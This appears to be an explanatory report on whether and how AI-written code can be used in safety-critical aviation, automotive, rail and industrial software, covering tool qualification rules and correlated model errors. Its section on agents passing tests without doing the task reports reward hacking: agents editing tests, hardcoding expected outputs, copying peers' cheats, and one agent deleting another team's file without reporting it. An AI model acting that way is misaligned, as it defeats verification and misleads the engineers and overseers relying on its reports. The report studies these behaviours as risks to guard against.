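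Programmers sometimes make the same mistake, but even when they make different ones, their versions can fail together because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that one input in 1,000 is hard, that each version has an even chance of failing on a hard input, and that no version fails on an easy one. Each version then fails on one input in 2,000. If these failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in four million. Instead, they fail together on one in 4,000, a thousand times as often.

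Littlewood and Strigini read the experiments as showing that several versions are still more reliable than one, though by much less than if the versions failed independently. But nobody can measure the gain at the very low failure rates that safety-critical software requires. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million hours. After 100 years of testing, an engineer would most likely have seen no joint failure, and might then assume independence and claim a failure rate hundreds of times too low.

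### What independence means in the standards

DO-178C uses "independence" in a different sense, to mean a separation of responsibilities that makes the evaluation objective. Verification is independent if someone other than the item's developer does it, or if a tool does equivalent verification. The standard requires this for only some objectives.

| Level | Objectives | Of which with independence |
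|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 30 |
| B | 69 | 18 |
| C | 62 | 5 |
| D | 26 | 2 |

At Level A, someone other than the programmer must check that the source code complies with the low-level requirements and the architecture, and that it is accurate and consistent. At Level B, only the check against the low-level requirements requires another person. At Levels C and D, only quality assurance must be independent, and it checks whether the team followed its own plans. The standard therefore lets a Level C programmer review their own code, although many companies don't.

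ISO 26262 uses "independence" in two senses. The first is organisational separation. Whoever assesses the functional safety of an ASIL D product must come from a different department or company, with separate management, resources and authority over release. The second is the absence of dependent failures, so that no common cause makes two parts of the car fail together dangerously. This second sense is close to the independence that Knight and Leveson tested.

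A second run of the same model is only weakly independent in any of these senses. Under DO-178C, a model that reviews code is a tool, and its verdict can replace a person's only if the applicant shows that the tool is reliable enough. A second engineer who uses the model but also reads the code provides the independence, but if the engineer merely passes on the model's verdict, the records will show two people when there was only one source of judgement. Statistically, the second run differs from the first only in the random choices made while generating the text. It may catch a slip caused by an unlucky choice, but if the model misreads a requirement most of the time, it will probably misread it again.

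A different model, ideally from another company, is a better candidate. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same developer shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and designs differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes grew more alike as the models improved, and that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves.

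Neither study measured errors in safety-critical code, and the models tested are now old, so the results don't show how often two current models would make the same mistake in a braking function. But they are evidence against assuming that a reviewing model from another developer will fail independently of the model that wrote the code, and the trend in the results gives no reason to expect that better models will solve the problem.

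AI-written versions of a program can differ from one another and still share the same mistakes. In *Galápagos* (2024), Ron, Gaspar and colleagues had language models write variants of C functions and kept only those that a program could prove equivalent to the original. The compiled variants differed enough to protect against real errors in a compiler, but because they were equivalent, any mistake in the original function would be in every variant.

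### Tests written by the model that wrote the code

Where DO-178C requires independence for tests of the low-level requirements, the person who wrote the source code from those requirements may not also write the test cases. AUMOVIO's engine-speed function illustrates why. Suppose a model reads the range of 800 to 6,000 as excluding its end points. Its code reports an error at exactly 800, and if the same model then writes the tests, it may well write one that treats this error as correct. The test passes, structural coverage is complete, and the trace links point to the right requirement. A tester who read the requirement differently would have found the conflict.

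*Software Testing in the Generative AI Era* (Schmidt, 2025) warns testers that an AI-written test may assert a wrong value that looks plausible and even seems to fit the documentation, so the test passes or fails for the wrong reason. Schmidt advises people to review every important AI-generated test, which means they still do some of the reading that the tests were meant to replace.

Language models write less accurate tests when they are shown faulty code. In *Rethinking the Influence of Source Code on Test Case Generation* (2024), Huang, Zhang and colleagues gave eleven models descriptions of programming tasks, together with either correct or faulty code, and asked for tests. On one set of tasks, 80% of the tests expected the right result when the code was correct, but only 57% did when it was faulty. Only the code changed between the two conditions, so the experiment isolates its effect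 well. Current models are much better at programming, so their rates have probably improved.

Some test-writing tools create another problem because they run each new test on the existing code and discard it if it fails. Mathews and Nagappan (2024) examined such tools in *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs*. If the code is wrong, a correct test fails, so the tool discards the tests that would have revealed the error and keeps those that confirm it. The rule that tests must come from requirements guards against both problems, as long as the model that writes the tests has no access to the code.

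### Agents that pass the tests without doing the task

The errors described so far were in code that attempted the task. AI agents also sometimes satisfy the automatic check on a task without doing what the task was for, which researchers call reward hacking. An agent might change the tests, or write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. The arithmetic of failure-free testing then no longer applies, because it treats the tests as a sample of the inputs the program will meet in service, and code fitted to the tests may behave quite differently on other inputs.

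*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. The agents could see the tests and a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of the agents cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents cheated.

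Companies that use teams of agents often have one agent write code and another test it, but the two may not be independent. In Vaid's experiments, agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated most of the time after seeing a teammate cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Agents that read each other's work can therefore share faults that they would not have had if they had worked separately.

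How often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks differs greatly between models. In the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. The highest rates it reports are 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

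The tracker uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and each variant runs five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a store of build files that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The tracker's overall rate includes bad behaviour like this, which isn't cheating on a test, so it doesn't show how often an agent would fit code to its tests.

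The scenarios show that some widely available agents take forbidden shortcuts in ordinary work, and that a company can greatly reduce the risk by choosing a different model. They don't show how those agents would behave when writing brake software in C from reviewed requirements, or whether such a project's checks would catch a shortcut. The figures are also imprecise. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. By the formula for failure-free testing, a model that never cheated in 125 runs could still have a true cheating rate of up to 2.4%, at 95% confidence. Even at a rate of 0.8%, an agent would cheat on about 40 tasks in a project of 5,000, and the test results would not show which ones.

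Cheating by coding agents is hard to count. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that researchers usually rely on human inspection or a language model acting as judge, and that both can be unreliable. Efroni built opportunities to cheat into a set of coding tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. NIST, the US standards agency, searched records of earlier evaluations, including the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. People confirmed every case it reported, but NIST warned that the search may have missed others. Reports from everyday use are even harder to interpret. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 public complaints from users about misbehaving agents, 45 of which involve tampering with tests. Nobody has verified these complaints, and there is no count of the tasks that went well.

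A safety-critical project has some protection that Vaid's agents lacked. Its tests come from the requirements, at Levels A and B someone other than the programmer writes many of them, and the team can hide them from the agent until the code is finished. An agent can't fit its code to a test it has never seen. But coding agents use test failures to improve their code, so a team that hides all its tests loses part of the productivity it wanted from the agent. The team can compromise by giving the agent one set of tests and hiding a second set. But once the agent has seen why its code failed a test from the second set, the team can no longer use that test as a hidden check.

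## When machine-written code may be used without being read

Aircraft and cars already run a lot of machine-written code that nobody has read. Compilers produce nearly all of their object code, and some manufacturers also use programs to generate source code. With these tools, as with AI coding tools, the manufacturer must either verify the output or qualify the tool, which means gathering evidence that engineers can rely on it.

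EASA (2026) applied this rule to AI in a paper for the September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. Tools "whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification", but people who rely on an output without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The paper is a non-binding contribution to discussion and covers AI-based tools in general, not code generators in particular.

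The rule comes from section 12.2 of DO-178C, which applies to every software tool. An applicant must qualify any tool used to eliminate, reduce or automate a process that DO-178C requires, unless the applicant verifies the tool's output. EASA's paper treats AI tools no more leniently than other tools. If anything, the word "independently" makes the paper stricter than DO-178C, which requires independence for only some objectives.

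### Tool qualification levels in aviation

DO-178C uses three criteria to classify tools by the damage that an error in the tool could do. The criterion a tool meets and the level of the airborne software determine the tool qualification level (TQL), which ranges from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5.

| Criterion | Possible effect of an error in the tool | Example | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
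|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It puts an error into the airborne software | A code generator | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2 | It misses an error, and the applicant has also used its results to drop or reduce other work | An analyser that shows overflow is impossible, so the applicant omits some robustness tests | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3 | It misses an error, but the applicant has dropped no other work | A checker for the coding standard | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

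Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, explains why Criterion 2 is stricter than Criterion 3 at Levels A and B. DO-178C requires several checks on software so that one can catch what another misses. An applicant who omits robustness tests because of the analyser's results removes one of those checks, and so needs stronger evidence that the analyser works.

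The companion document DO-330 sets the objectives for each TQL. At TQL-5, the applicant writes down what it needs the tool to do and shows that the tool does it in the environment where engineers will use it. At TQL-4 and stricter levels, the tool's developer must also supply requirements that describe every function of the tool, including any the applicant didn't ask for, and verify the tool against them. At TQL-1, the developer follows much the same process as for Level A airborne software, with a documented design, reviewed code and structural coverage. EASA accepts section 12.2 and DO-330 together as a way to qualify tools.

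### Tool classification in cars and industry

Part 8 of ISO 26262 assigns a tool confidence level (TCL) to each use of a tool, based on two ratings. Tool impact is TI1 if a malfunctioning tool can't introduce an error into a safety-related part of the car or fail to detect one, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection is TD1 if the manufacturer has high confidence that its process will prevent or detect such an error, TD2 if it has medium confidence, and TD3 in all other cases.

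| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TI1** | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| **TI2** | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. For the other levels, ISO 26262 offers four methods: confidence from earlier use, evaluation of the tool's development process, validation, and development under a safety standard. For a TCL3 tool, it highly recommends the first two methods at ASIL A and B, and the last two at ASIL C and D.

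IEC 61508 classifies development tools by what their output can do:

- **T1** tools, such as text editors, produce nothing that contributes to the executable program.
- **T2** tools, such as coverage analysers, can miss an error in the program but can't create one.
- **T3** tools, such as compilers, produce output that contributes directly or indirectly to the executable program.

A company that uses a T3 tool needs evidence that the tool conforms to its specification or manual, usually from a record of successful use and from tests. Without this evidence, the company must control the failures that errors in the tool could cause in the finished system.

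### One AI tool, with and without verification

Suppose an AI coding tool writes a function from a reviewed requirement, for software at the strictest level of each standard. Engineers could verify the code as fully as they would a colleague's, or the company could accept it without verifying it.

| Standard and level | Engineers fully verify the code | The company accepts the code as it stands |
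|---|---|---|
| DO-178C, Level A | No qualification | Criterion 1, so TQL-1 |
| ISO 26262, ASIL D | TI2 and TD1, so TCL1; no qualification | TI2 and TD3, so TCL3; the company must qualify the tool, preferably by validation or development under a safety standard |
| IEC 61508, SIL 4 | T3; the engineers' checks control the tool's errors | T3; the company needs evidence that the tool conforms to its specification |

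IEC 61508 classifies a tool by where its output goes, so an AI assistant's class is the same whether or not a programmer reads its code. T3 is the more natural reading, because the assistant's suggestions end up in the program. A company might still argue that if a programmer reads and edits the suggestions, the assistant is just an elaborate text editor and therefore T1.

ISO 26262 leaves more room for judgement than DO-178C. A manufacturer that tests the code thoroughly but doesn't review it could argue for TD2, and so for TCL2. It could also claim TD1 because a person approves every change, but that claim depends on how well the person can find the errors.

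Under DO-178C, verifying the output saves less work than qualifying the tool. *Dissimilar tools* (Pothon, 2015) explains that an applicant with a qualified code generator may be able to run fewer tests against the low-level requirements, because qualifying the tool already involved similar tests. An applicant with an unqualified generator cannot reduce this testing. An unqualified AI tool can therefore speed up the writing of Level A code, but the team still has to do all the testing.

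At Level D, where DO-178C has no objectives for source code, tests of the executable program against the high-level requirements count as full verification. On this reading, the AI tool needs no qualification even if nobody reads its code. If the applicant also wanted to skip those tests, the tool would need qualification at TQL-4.

### When another tool does the checking

Verification doesn't always require a human reader. DO-330 allows an applicant to check the output of an unqualified tool with a qualified one. Pothon reports that this has worked for generators of configuration data and databases, where engineers can define the correct output exactly. For source code generated from design models, applicants still need some manual reviews. To replace those reviews, a checking tool would have to find every departure from the low-level requirements and the architecture, including unrequested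 functions. Running time, memory use and floating-point arithmetic need further analysis.

Pothon also describes a scheme with two code generators. The first produces the code for the aircraft, the second produces its own version from the same design model, and a checker compares the two. The first generator needs no qualification. The second generator and the checker, treated as one tool, need only TQL-5, even for Level A software, provided that the applicant uses them only to verify source code. The scheme works only if the generators don't make the same mistake, so they must not share components such as code libraries.

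A company might try this with two language models. Because two correct C functions can look completely different, the checker would have to establish that they behave identically, which is much harder than comparing text. The company would also still have to qualify the second model and the checker. Evidence that different models often make the same mistakes would count against treating them as dissimilar. Even for conventional generators, Pothon's analysis is one expert's view, and an industry forum that discussed the question couldn't reach a consensus.

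### Machine output that people already leave unread

Engineers rarely qualify an ordinary compiler. Instead, they test the executable program, on the target computer where necessary, without reading most of the object code. Under DO-178C, the compiler is acceptable for that product once the program has passed verification. At Level A, engineers also look for object code that doesn't trace to the source.

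Engineers can also leave source code unread if it comes from a qualified code generator. One example is KCG, part of the SCADE tools from the software company Ansys. Engineers describe the software as a model in a language with precisely defined meanings, and KCG translates the model into C. Fairclough (2025), in *Your Guide To Implementing the DO-178C Standard*, quotes an Ansys manager who says users don't need to spend time on detailed manual code reviews or on tests that compare the model with the code. Fairclough also works for Ansys, so this is a vendor's account, but it agrees with what Pothon writes about qualified generators in general. People still have to review the model, which replaces some of the written requirements.

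Most generators don't have this status. Denney and Fischer's *A Verification-Driven Approach to Traceability and Documentation for Auto-Generated Mathematical Software* notes that people must therefore still fully test and review the generated code. Their *Extending Source Code Generators for Evidence-based Software Certification* calls it infeasible to verify a realistic generator to the same level as its code. It proposes a generator that supplies evidence along with the code, so that people need to trust a small, carefully designed core instead of the whole generator. Judging by KCG, "infeasible" seems too strong for a generator with a small and precise input language, but it seems right for more general tools.

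CompCert is a C compiler with a computer-checked mathematical proof that the assembly code it generates behaves as the C source specifies. A team led by Xavier Leroy at Inria, the French computer science institute, developed the proof. Ordinary compilers sometimes generate wrong code without warning. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah fed randomly generated programs to a range of C compilers and found errors in all of them. In CompCert, they found errors only in parts that the proof didn't cover. The proof applies to every program that CompCert compiles, whereas a test covers only some inputs to one program. The proof doesn't show that the C source is correct, so people still have to verify the source.

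NASA is stricter about generated source code. The rule that projects must verify such code like hand-written code is part of NASA's *SWE-146*, a requirement in the agency's software engineering directive. The project manager must also define how the project will:

- verify and validate the generating tools
- control versions of the tools, their input and output, and any changes made to the output
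- limit the use of generated code, and compare actual use with the plan
- handle manual changes to generated code.

An earlier version required projects to verify and validate generated code, but didn't specify the standard. NASA adds in its handbook that projects must verify even code generated by Simulink and MATLAB, two widely used engineering tools that earlier projects have tested extensively. SWE-146 doesn't appear to include the exemption that DO-178C gives to qualified generators. Its wording is broad enough to cover an AI coding tool, in which case the project would have to keep the prompts under version control along with the code.

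### Whether an AI tool is like a compiler

Some programmers argue that nobody needs to read what an AI tool produces, since nobody reads what a compiler produces. They say that programmers once wrote assembly code by hand, then learned to trust compilers, and will come to trust AI tools with source code in the same way. Some of the argument's premises are stronger than others.

People who develop safety-critical software test compiler output, so it isn't an example of machine-written code that is accepted without checking. Testing AI-written source code that nobody has read is a weaker safeguard. An engineer has already reviewed the C code that goes into the compiler, so a mistake in it has to get past both a reviewer and the tests. If nobody reads the AI-written source, only the tests can catch a mistake, and tests alone can't provide enough confidence for the most critical software.

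The argument also assumes that the tool's input determines what the output should do. This is largely true of C, especially if the project's coding standard bans constructions that the language leaves undefined, but not of a casual request in English. The comparison is fairer if the AI tool works from reviewed low-level requirements, because the source code would then relate to the requirements much as object code relates to source code. But even careful English can be ambiguous, as with the end points of AUMOVIO's engine-speed range. A company could remove the ambiguity by writing its requirements in a formal language, but then a conventional generator such as KCG could probably translate them into code.

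Another premise is that experience with a tool is evidence about its next output. A compiler applies the same translation rules to every program, so thousands of earlier users have tested most of the rules that a new program needs. A language model has no such fixed rules for users to test, and it may translate one requirement correctly but mistranslate another that differs by a single word.

Finally, the two tools make different kinds of errors, though the argument treats them as similar. An AI tool could add a condition that deploys a thrust reverser when a sensor fails. A compiler won't, because it has no information about thrust reversers. It adds only a few familiar kinds of code, so engineers can learn a lot from samples of the object code.

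KCG and CompCert show that people can safely use code without reading it if they have enough evidence that the tool works correctly and have checked its input. It is not yet known whether anyone could gather such evidence about a language model.

### What stops a language model from being qualified

In *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, Seres (2025) calls DO-330 qualification "currently not feasible" for language models and recommends that companies instead record everything AI has generated and whether someone has reviewed it. Seres works for Astra Labs, a German company developing an AI product for process assurance. The presentation doesn't explain why qualification is infeasible, but comparing language models with the requirements of DO-330 shows four obstacles.

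The most basic obstacle is that nobody can completely specify what the tool must do. At TQL-4 and stricter levels, the tool requirements have to cover all its functions, and a general-purpose language model can do far more than anyone has listed. A company could restrict the model to translating low-level requirements into C, but it would still have to define a correct translation for every possible requirement in English. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) lists the lack of a specification written in advance among the problems of verifying AI.

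The lack of a specification also undermines the tests. Pothon explains that developers of a code generator can test it with sets of input files that represent whole classes of input. This works because a modelling language has a limited number of building blocks, so developers can test each block and the permitted combinations, whereas English has no comparable set of building blocks.

DO-330 also requires the tool's developer to identify the ways the tool can fail and define how it should respond, so that it doesn't produce wrong output. Many tool errors are harmless. Pothon's examples are a crash, code that the compiler rejects, and mistakes only in the comments. An error is dangerous when the code compiles but departs from the input, and no later check catches it. Language models are prone to this kind of error. If two requirements conflict, a conventional generator can be designed to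 stop with an error message, while a language model may write fluent code that implements only one of them.

Varying output is another obstacle, because a test is weak evidence about a tool that may respond differently next time. Even with random word choice turned off, a model on a shared server may answer the same request differently, because changes in how the server groups requests can cause small rounding differences that change a word. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) notes that carmakers require deterministic processes that they can audit.

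A supplier may replace an online model several times a year, sometimes without changing its name. EASA's guidance calls for an analysis of the effects when a qualified tool or its operating environment changes. IEC 61508 requires companies to qualify each new version of a tool, although they may reuse earlier evidence if the new version is unlikely to contain significant new faults. Under ISO 26262, confidence gained from earlier use of a tool applies only to the version used.

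The last obstacle is the model's internal design. At TQL-1, the developer must derive the tool's code from its requirements, review the code and measure structural coverage. A company could do this for the program that runs the model, which mostly multiplies and adds large tables of numbers. But those numbers determine what the model writes, and they come from training, not from requirements. Nobody can trace a requirement such as "include the end points of a range" to particular numbers and review them. Structural coverage would be weak evidence, because almost any request would run most of the program. ISO/IEC TR 5469 makes a similar distinction. Developers can apply existing safety standards to the software libraries under a neural network, but the trained model will probably need other methods, or there may be no adequate method.

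### What freezing the model would solve

A company can freeze a model by keeping a copy of the model's weights on its own computers, turning off random sampling, and never changing the software or hardware that runs it. This prevents version changes and removes nearly all other variation, so the same request almost always produces the same code and engineers can reproduce the errors they find.

Freezing a model can make its output repeatable, but not necessarily predictable. A frozen model may still write different code after a harmless change in the wording of a requirement, and nobody could say in advance which changes matter. The model also lacks a complete specification and a design that anyone can review. Freezing a general language model therefore isn't enough to meet TQL-1, and probably not TQL-4 either.

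Freezing the model would let a company measure how often it makes mistakes. To be 99% confident that the model gets fewer than one function in 100,000 wrong, the company would need about 460,000 functions in a row without an error, by the formula for failure-free testing, with each function checked by a reliable method. The result would apply only to that version of the model and to requirements like those in the sample. It also wouldn't meet the objectives of DO-330, which concern how the developer built and verified the tool. An applicant could offer the result as part of an alternative method, but would have to persuade the authority to accept it.

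A frozen model has a better chance of qualifying at TQL-5, where the standards require less and the applicant doesn't need to know how the developer built the tool. A model that does one narrow check, such as finding comments that contradict the code, might qualify if engineers could define the check exactly and test the model well. But the more exactly they can define the check, the more likely an ordinary program could do it.

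ISO 26262 may leave more room for using a model to write code. A carmaker could try to qualify a frozen model for ASIL A or B based on earlier use, if it had used the same version for similar tasks and systematically recorded the errors. It would first have to verify the model's code long enough to build that record. Persuading an assessor might also be difficult. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* reports that assessment bodies such as the TÜVs have no formal criteria for accepting certification evidence generated by machine learning. Such evidence includes documents such as failure analyses, not product code, but assessors would face similar questions about both.

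### International guidance on AI as a development tool

TR 5469, published in January 2024, was an early attempt by ISO and IEC to connect AI with functional safety standards such as IEC 61508. It is an informative report, so companies can't claim compliance with it as they can with a standard. Most of it concerns AI in the product, but its scope includes the use of AI to design and develop safety-related functions.

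The report classifies AI by its use and by how well existing methods can assure it. Usage Levels B1 and B2 cover AI that a company uses only during development. The level is B1 if "automated decision-making of the function developed using AI technology is possible", and B2 if it isn't. The report gives no example involving a coding assistant, and it's unclear whether the AI tool or the finished function makes the decisions.

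The other part of the classification has three classes. In Class I, developers can apply existing safety standards to the AI technology. In Class II, they can achieve the necessary safety properties with additional methods. In Class III, no known set of properties and methods would reduce the risk enough. According to the report, deep learning models will probably fall into Class II or III more often than Class I. If a large language model is in Class III, the report offers no method for relying on it, even as a development tool. However, the classification doesn't separate a tool whose output engineers fully verify from one whose output they accept unread, although that distinction is decisive in DO-178C and EASA's paper.

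A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, may fill this gap. ISO and IEC first planned a single document, then divided it into requirements (Part 1), guidance (Part 2) and examples (Part 3). According to *Artificial intelligence*, the page for Part 1 from the German standards body DIN, companies should use Part 1 alongside the relevant functional safety standards. Its scope is slightly wider than TR 5469's, because it covers AI used to verify safety functions as well as to design and develop them. ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* for Part 2 states that a joint working group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing the series.

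According to slides from a June 2026 workshop by ELISA, an open-source project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, the draft has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. The slides don't describe the appendix's content, so it isn't clear whether it follows the rule that either the output must be verified or the tool must be qualified, or whether it adds a new way to qualify language models.

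The slides still listed the series as a draft. Voting and comments on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* closed on 11 April 2026, according to its catalogue entry. The draft appendix could change before publication, and publishing the technical specification would not by itself change what DO-178C or ISO 26262 requires.

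## Where standards and regulators forbid or limit AI-generated code

There is no known outright ban on AI-generated code in the main standards and regulations for safety-critical software. Several rules do restrict AI, though, and some of them are easy to mistake for a ban. A rule that bears on AI-written code can do one of four things:

- forbid AI-generated code
- limit AI in the product, or set conditions for it
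- require people to review what an AI tool produces
- make no special provision for AI tools, so that AI-written code must meet the same requirements as any other code.

A company that mistakes a limit on neural networks for a ban on AI coding tools may give up useful tools for no reason. It is also a mistake to assume that a standard allows these tools because it doesn't mention them. Several of these standards are older than AI coding tools, so the omission doesn't show that anyone considered the tools and decided to allow them.

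### Rail

Table A.3 of EN 50716, the standard for rail software, rates techniques for each safety integrity level. Line 13, "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning", looks like a ban. Part 3 of IEC 61508, the general industrial standard, has a similar line with a narrower name.

| Entry | Basic Integrity | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN 50716, Table A.3: AI and machine learning | No rating | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended |
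| IEC 61508-3, Table A.2: AI fault correction | Level doesn't exist | No rating | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended |

The table's "not recommended" rating is weaker than a prohibition, even for the technique itself. A project may still use the technique if it records its reasons, which the assessor can then challenge. The table alone therefore does not rule out using an AI tool to write code for a signalling system.

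The table rates techniques for the software architecture, the way engineers structure the finished program, rather than coding tools. It lists AI as something engineers might build into the program, alongside defensive programming and error-detecting codes, which help a program cope with faults while it runs.

Line 13 would apply to level-crossing controls that use a trained model to decide from camera images whether a car is stuck on the track, because the product would contain machine learning. It would not apply if a language model only drafted a C function that compares two sensor readings and keeps the signal red when they disagree, because the product would then contain only ordinary C. The rest of the standard would still apply to that code.

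EN 50716's wording has made the misreading easier. Its predecessor, EN 50128, listed "Artificial Intelligence – Fault Correction", which clearly describes something a running system does. EN 50716 dropped the reference to fault correction, and the new name could describe almost any use of AI.

The committee responsible for EN 50716 is trying to correct the misunderstanding. Its draft amendment A1, dated April 2026, would add a sentence to the standard's clause on architecture. According to sample text from the online standards seller iTeh Standards, Table A.3 covers "run-time functions" and is "not directly applicable" to support tools or the production of source code. The table would still apply to a small trained model that a coding agent added to the level crossing program, just as if a person had added it.

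A new note in the draft states that AI can be part of tools in classes T1, T2 and T3. EN 50716 uses the same three classes as IEC 61508. T3 covers tools whose output goes into the executable program, so the standard probably does not ban AI tools from writing code. The draft also gives "generating code from natural language specifications" as an example of what generative AI does.

The draft also explains why the committee is keeping its restriction on AI in the product. Besides the lack of traceability, it lists four problems with trained models that nobody can yet be confident of solving:

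- making the training data complete and accurate enough
- verifying the trained software, whose structure nobody can see or analyse
- checking that the model has learned the right function
- dealing with adversarial attacks and the model's lack of causal understanding.

These problems don't apply in the same way to C code that a language model wrote, which engineers can check with the methods they already use for other C code.

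Most of the draft's advice on AI tools concerns reproducibility. Cloud-based tools may rely on models and data that change, so the draft says a project should record their versions and consider keeping local copies in case the vendor withdraws or changes the tool. A supplier can keep a local copy of an open-weight model, but usually not of one offered only online. In such cases, the draft suggests coordinating with the vendor. iTeh Standards' overview of the draft also mentions guidance on output validation, independence of roles, and user competence.

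None of this would be a new requirement. The draft's foreword describes the amendment's main purpose as "informative guidance". Members of CENELEC, the European body that publishes the standard, had until 26 June 2026 to respond, and the text could still change before its planned publication on 25 April 2027. Because the amendment only clarifies the existing rules, a supplier can already argue that Table A.3 doesn't cover its coding tools. But until the amendment is published, the supplier may have to persuade its assessor without an official text to cite.

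### AI fault correction in IEC 61508

The entry in IEC 61508-3 is harder to misread because the standard explains the term "AI fault correction". The term refers to an AI system that forecasts faults, corrects them or limits their effects as part of the safety system's operation.

This entry would apply to an agent that patched a chemical plant's control software while the plant was running, but not if the agent fixed the same mistake on a developer's computer before release, because engineers could still verify the corrected program before anyone relied on it.

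The current edition of IEC 61508 predates AI tools that can write useful programs from a description. The planned third edition's scope includes AI as a "software technology class", which suggests that it will still treat AI mainly as part of the product. Until that edition is published, a company that uses an AI coding tool under the standard has to follow its ordinary rules for T3 tools.

### Aviation

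Neither the FAA nor EASA is known to have a rule specifically on AI-written airborne code. DO-178C dates from 2011 and doesn't mention language models. Under both agencies' guidance, the standard's ordinary objectives and tool qualification rules apply whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

EASA is writing new rules on AI, but they mainly concern AI in the product. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Waller's slides from November 2025, divides the agency's work up to 2027 into three strands: exploration of further kinds of AI, rulemaking on "AI trustworthiness", and trustworthy AI tools. Its examples of AI in aviation include detecting other aircraft with cameras, helping mechanics inspect an aircraft, and spotting debris on a runway, but none is a tool for writing software.

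EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for the safe use of AI in aviation, written in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning. EASA intends to add generative AI, reinforcement learning and some other techniques later.

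EASA sorts AI systems into levels by how they work with their users, according to its paper for the September 2026 conference. Level 1 AI assists a person. Level 2 AI cooperates with a person and can make decisions or act under human oversight. Level 3 AI operates with little or no real-time human intervention. NPA 2025-07 covers Levels 1 and 2. An AI-written function that calculates airspeed has no level, because the finished function contains no AI for the pilot to work with.

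The proposal also includes guidance on human factors, and the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. That oversight applies to a system in use and doesn't require programmers to review AI-written code. For example, a controller might watch the suggestions of an AI system that predicts conflicts between aircraft.

A second proposal, due in 2026, was to bring the general framework into the rules for each field of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that EASA also hoped to encourage "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas". In September 2026, Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* described the agency as still moving towards requirements for particular fields.

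On 3 June 2026 the agency also published Proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper on AI, which is guidance rather than regulation. EASA (2026) announced that the paper extends the earlier guidance to Level 3 AI, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, and accepted comments until 12 August. The announcement doesn't mention coding tools, but the paper may still be relevant to them, since the open-source project ELISA referred to it in its workshop slides, *AI-based Tooling* (2026). For now, EASA's clearest public position on tools is the principle in its conference paper that someone must either verify a tool's output independently or qualify the tool.

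### The planned standard for machine learning in aircraft

Two standards organisations, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, have been jointly developing a standard for machine learning in aviation since 2019. EUROCAE calls it ED-324 and SAE calls it ARP6983. It would cover systems on aircraft and in air traffic management, and could give applicants an accepted way to get a trained model approved.

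According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), slides for a meeting with the FAA, the first issue of the draft covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they go into service. Applicants may use it only up to Level C. An applicant who wanted a neural network in Level A or B software would have to develop another method and persuade the authority to accept it.

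This limit doesn't apply to AI-written source code. The working group intends the document to fill a gap without disturbing the existing standards. Its diagram places ordinary software under DO-178C, even when it runs next to a trained model. If an AI tool writes the C code that prepares camera images for a neural network, the network would come under ED-324 and the C code under DO-178C.

DO-178C has no objective that requires a human author. The slides describe conventional software design as "done by humans for humans", and therefore explainable and auditable, which could support a stricter view. But the phrase describes how the industry has worked until now, and AI-written C can also be clear enough for people to explain and audit.

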